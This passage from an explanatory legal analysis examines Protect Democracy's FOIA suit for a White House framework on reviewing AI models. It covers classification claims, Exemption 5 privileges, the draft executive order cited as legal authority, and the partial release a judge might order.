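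The government has a reasonable answer. Courts do not treat a general remark by an unnamed official as an official disclosure. The framework could also have been unclassified in August and classified by October. Under the president's rules, officials may classify a document after someone requests it, as long as they have not already released it to the public and a senior official takes part in the decision. The government could also argue that Protect Democracy cannot now ask for classified information because its complaint disclaimed any interest in it. That argument would be rather technical, since the group has asked for this text by description from the start.

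If officials did classify the framework late, they will have to explain what changed. The same rules forbid classifying information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. A judge might wonder why a document that was discussed as unclassified in August needed to be classified after a lawsuit.

ONCD's letter also uses the phrase "grave damage", which does not match any of the three classification levels. Those levels cover information whose release could cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage". The wording may only be loose drafting, but the government will need to tell the court which level applies, who chose it and when.

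If the framework was already classified on 4 August, everyone who read it at the briefing should have had a security clearance. They may have, because large AI companies do sensitive government work and some of their staff hold clearances. The ban on scanning and photographing the text is consistent with classification, but officials could have imposed it on any document they wanted to keep private.

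The emails are harder to explain, because officials are not allowed to send classified information over ordinary email. The government could say that it used a secure system. It could also argue that the full list of names reveals something sensitive, such as which banks and power companies are getting help and which are not, even if each name alone is harmless. The classification rules allow a list to be classified for that reason.

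Perhaps the most likely explanation is that a few passages are classified and the official was talking about the rest. For example, the framework might state the threshold for a covered model, which the government treats as secret. In that case the government should be able to release most of the seven pages. Officials are supposed to mark each paragraph of a classified document with its level, so the markings would show the judge which paragraphs are unclassified.

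### A draft order as the legal authority

Protect Democracy asked for records that identify the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. In reply, ONCD listed only one record, the draft executive order of 24 May. ONCD said the draft includes a discussion of authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law.

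An unsigned draft order can't authorise anything, and the signed version does not name a statute for the framework. The index therefore does not show that officials wrote down a specific legal basis after Trump signed the order, which is consistent with Protect Democracy's suspicion that they had none.

The government can answer that it doesn't need much authority for a voluntary scheme. A president can tell officials to meet companies, and a company can let the government test its product, without a new law. Congress has to authorise compulsion and spending, and the framework on its face involves no compulsion. FOIA also gives people a right to records, not explanations. If the only document on the question is a draft with lawyers' comments, the agency has to list that document, however unsatisfying it is.

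This answer is convincing if companies are free to refuse the review, but less so if officials use the framework to decide who may receive a model and companies feel unable to say no. The judge in the FOIA case will decide only whether the government may withhold the draft. Deciding whether the framework is legal would take a different lawsuit.

The government will probably win on the draft itself. Exemption 5 was written to protect drafts and legal advice, and the Justice Department often defends the secrecy of this office's work. In a May 2026 brief in another case, the U.S. government (2026) argued that it could withhold one of the office's memoranda in full. The ACLU, which wanted the memorandum, disagreed in its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Protect Democracy's best chance is to show that officials later adopted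 the lawyers' reasoning as their own policy, which can end the privilege. It could also ask separately for any plain statements of fact in the draft, such as a list of statutes.

### Internal deliberations that companies have read

ONCD also withheld the framework under Exemption 5, which covers communications within and between agencies. Bot Mutiny reports that ONCD claimed privileges under this exemption for deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications, but does not say which ones ONCD applied to the framework.

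The claim that the framework is an internal deliberation is hard to defend. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 does not cover an agency's communications with outsiders pursuing their own interests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edited the July draft, and officials showed the final text to several more companies. Those companies have a lot of money at stake in it. Deliberations also end when officials reach a decision, and a White House official said publicly that the framework was complete.

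The government could reply that the text was still changing. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a document is final only if the agency treats it as final, and defenders of the secrecy cited the framework's "evolving nature" in August. But a rule can be in force while still open to revision. If officials were approving trusted partners under the framework in September, they were treating it as more than a proposal.

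The presidential communications privilege gives the government a better argument because it can cover final documents. Officials might have sent the framework to Trump or a senior adviser for approval. The government could also argue that it let the companies read the framework but never gave them a copy, so it did not release it in the ordinary sense.

A 2013 ruling by a judge in the same court is a problem for this argument. The Obama administration had refused to release a presidential directive on global development, although officials had circulated it widely within the government. The judge ordered the administration to release it, and objected to the idea that the government could carry out a policy while keeping it secret. Trump's officials have gone further by showing their text to private companies. But the 2013 directive was unclassified, so the ruling would help Protect Democracy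 only if the government's claim under Exemption 1 fails.

### What a judge could order

Bot Mutiny wrote on 6 November that the documents it had reviewed included no court ruling on the exemptions. In most FOIA cases, both sides next ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The government would submit sworn statements from officials to support the index, and Protect Democracy would argue that the statements were too vague or applied the wrong test.

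The judge could accept the government's explanation and end the case. Judges give a lot of weight to officials' statements about national security and very rarely order the release of a document they accept is properly classified. But the government can't win just by repeating the words of the exemption. In *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), according to a Justice Department summary, a judge found that intelligence officials had offered "little more than boilerplate language" about two withheld pages. The judge added that deference "is not equivalent to acquiescence".

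A judge who is not satisfied often gives the agency a second chance. In a case that began in 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the CIA to redo parts of its index or produce the documents. The agencies involved then reviewed 36 documents again and released eight without redactions. A similar order seems quite likely here if the government's sworn statements add nothing to the index. It would at least force officials to state when they classified the framework and what harm they expect from releasing it.

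The judge could also read the framework in private, which FOIA allows. Judges tend to do this when few pages are in dispute, and the framework has only seven. The judge could then check the government's claim that it cannot release any part of the text, which is probably its weakest claim. A procedure for reviewing AI models must contain some sentences that repeat what Trump has already published in the executive order, and it is hard to see how releasing those could harm national security.

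If Protect Democracy succeeds, it will therefore most likely win only a partial release. The public might see how a company asks for a review and when the 30 days start, with the security arrangements and any threshold blacked out. The names of the trusted partners would probably stay secret.

If the judge ordered officials to release text that they considered classified, the government would almost certainly appeal and ask the courts to keep the text secret in the meantime, because publication is irreversible. The appeal could take a long time. The White House could end the dispute much sooner by publishing the framework itself. FOIA's exemptions mostly permit secrecy without requiring it, and the president can declassify the text at any time.
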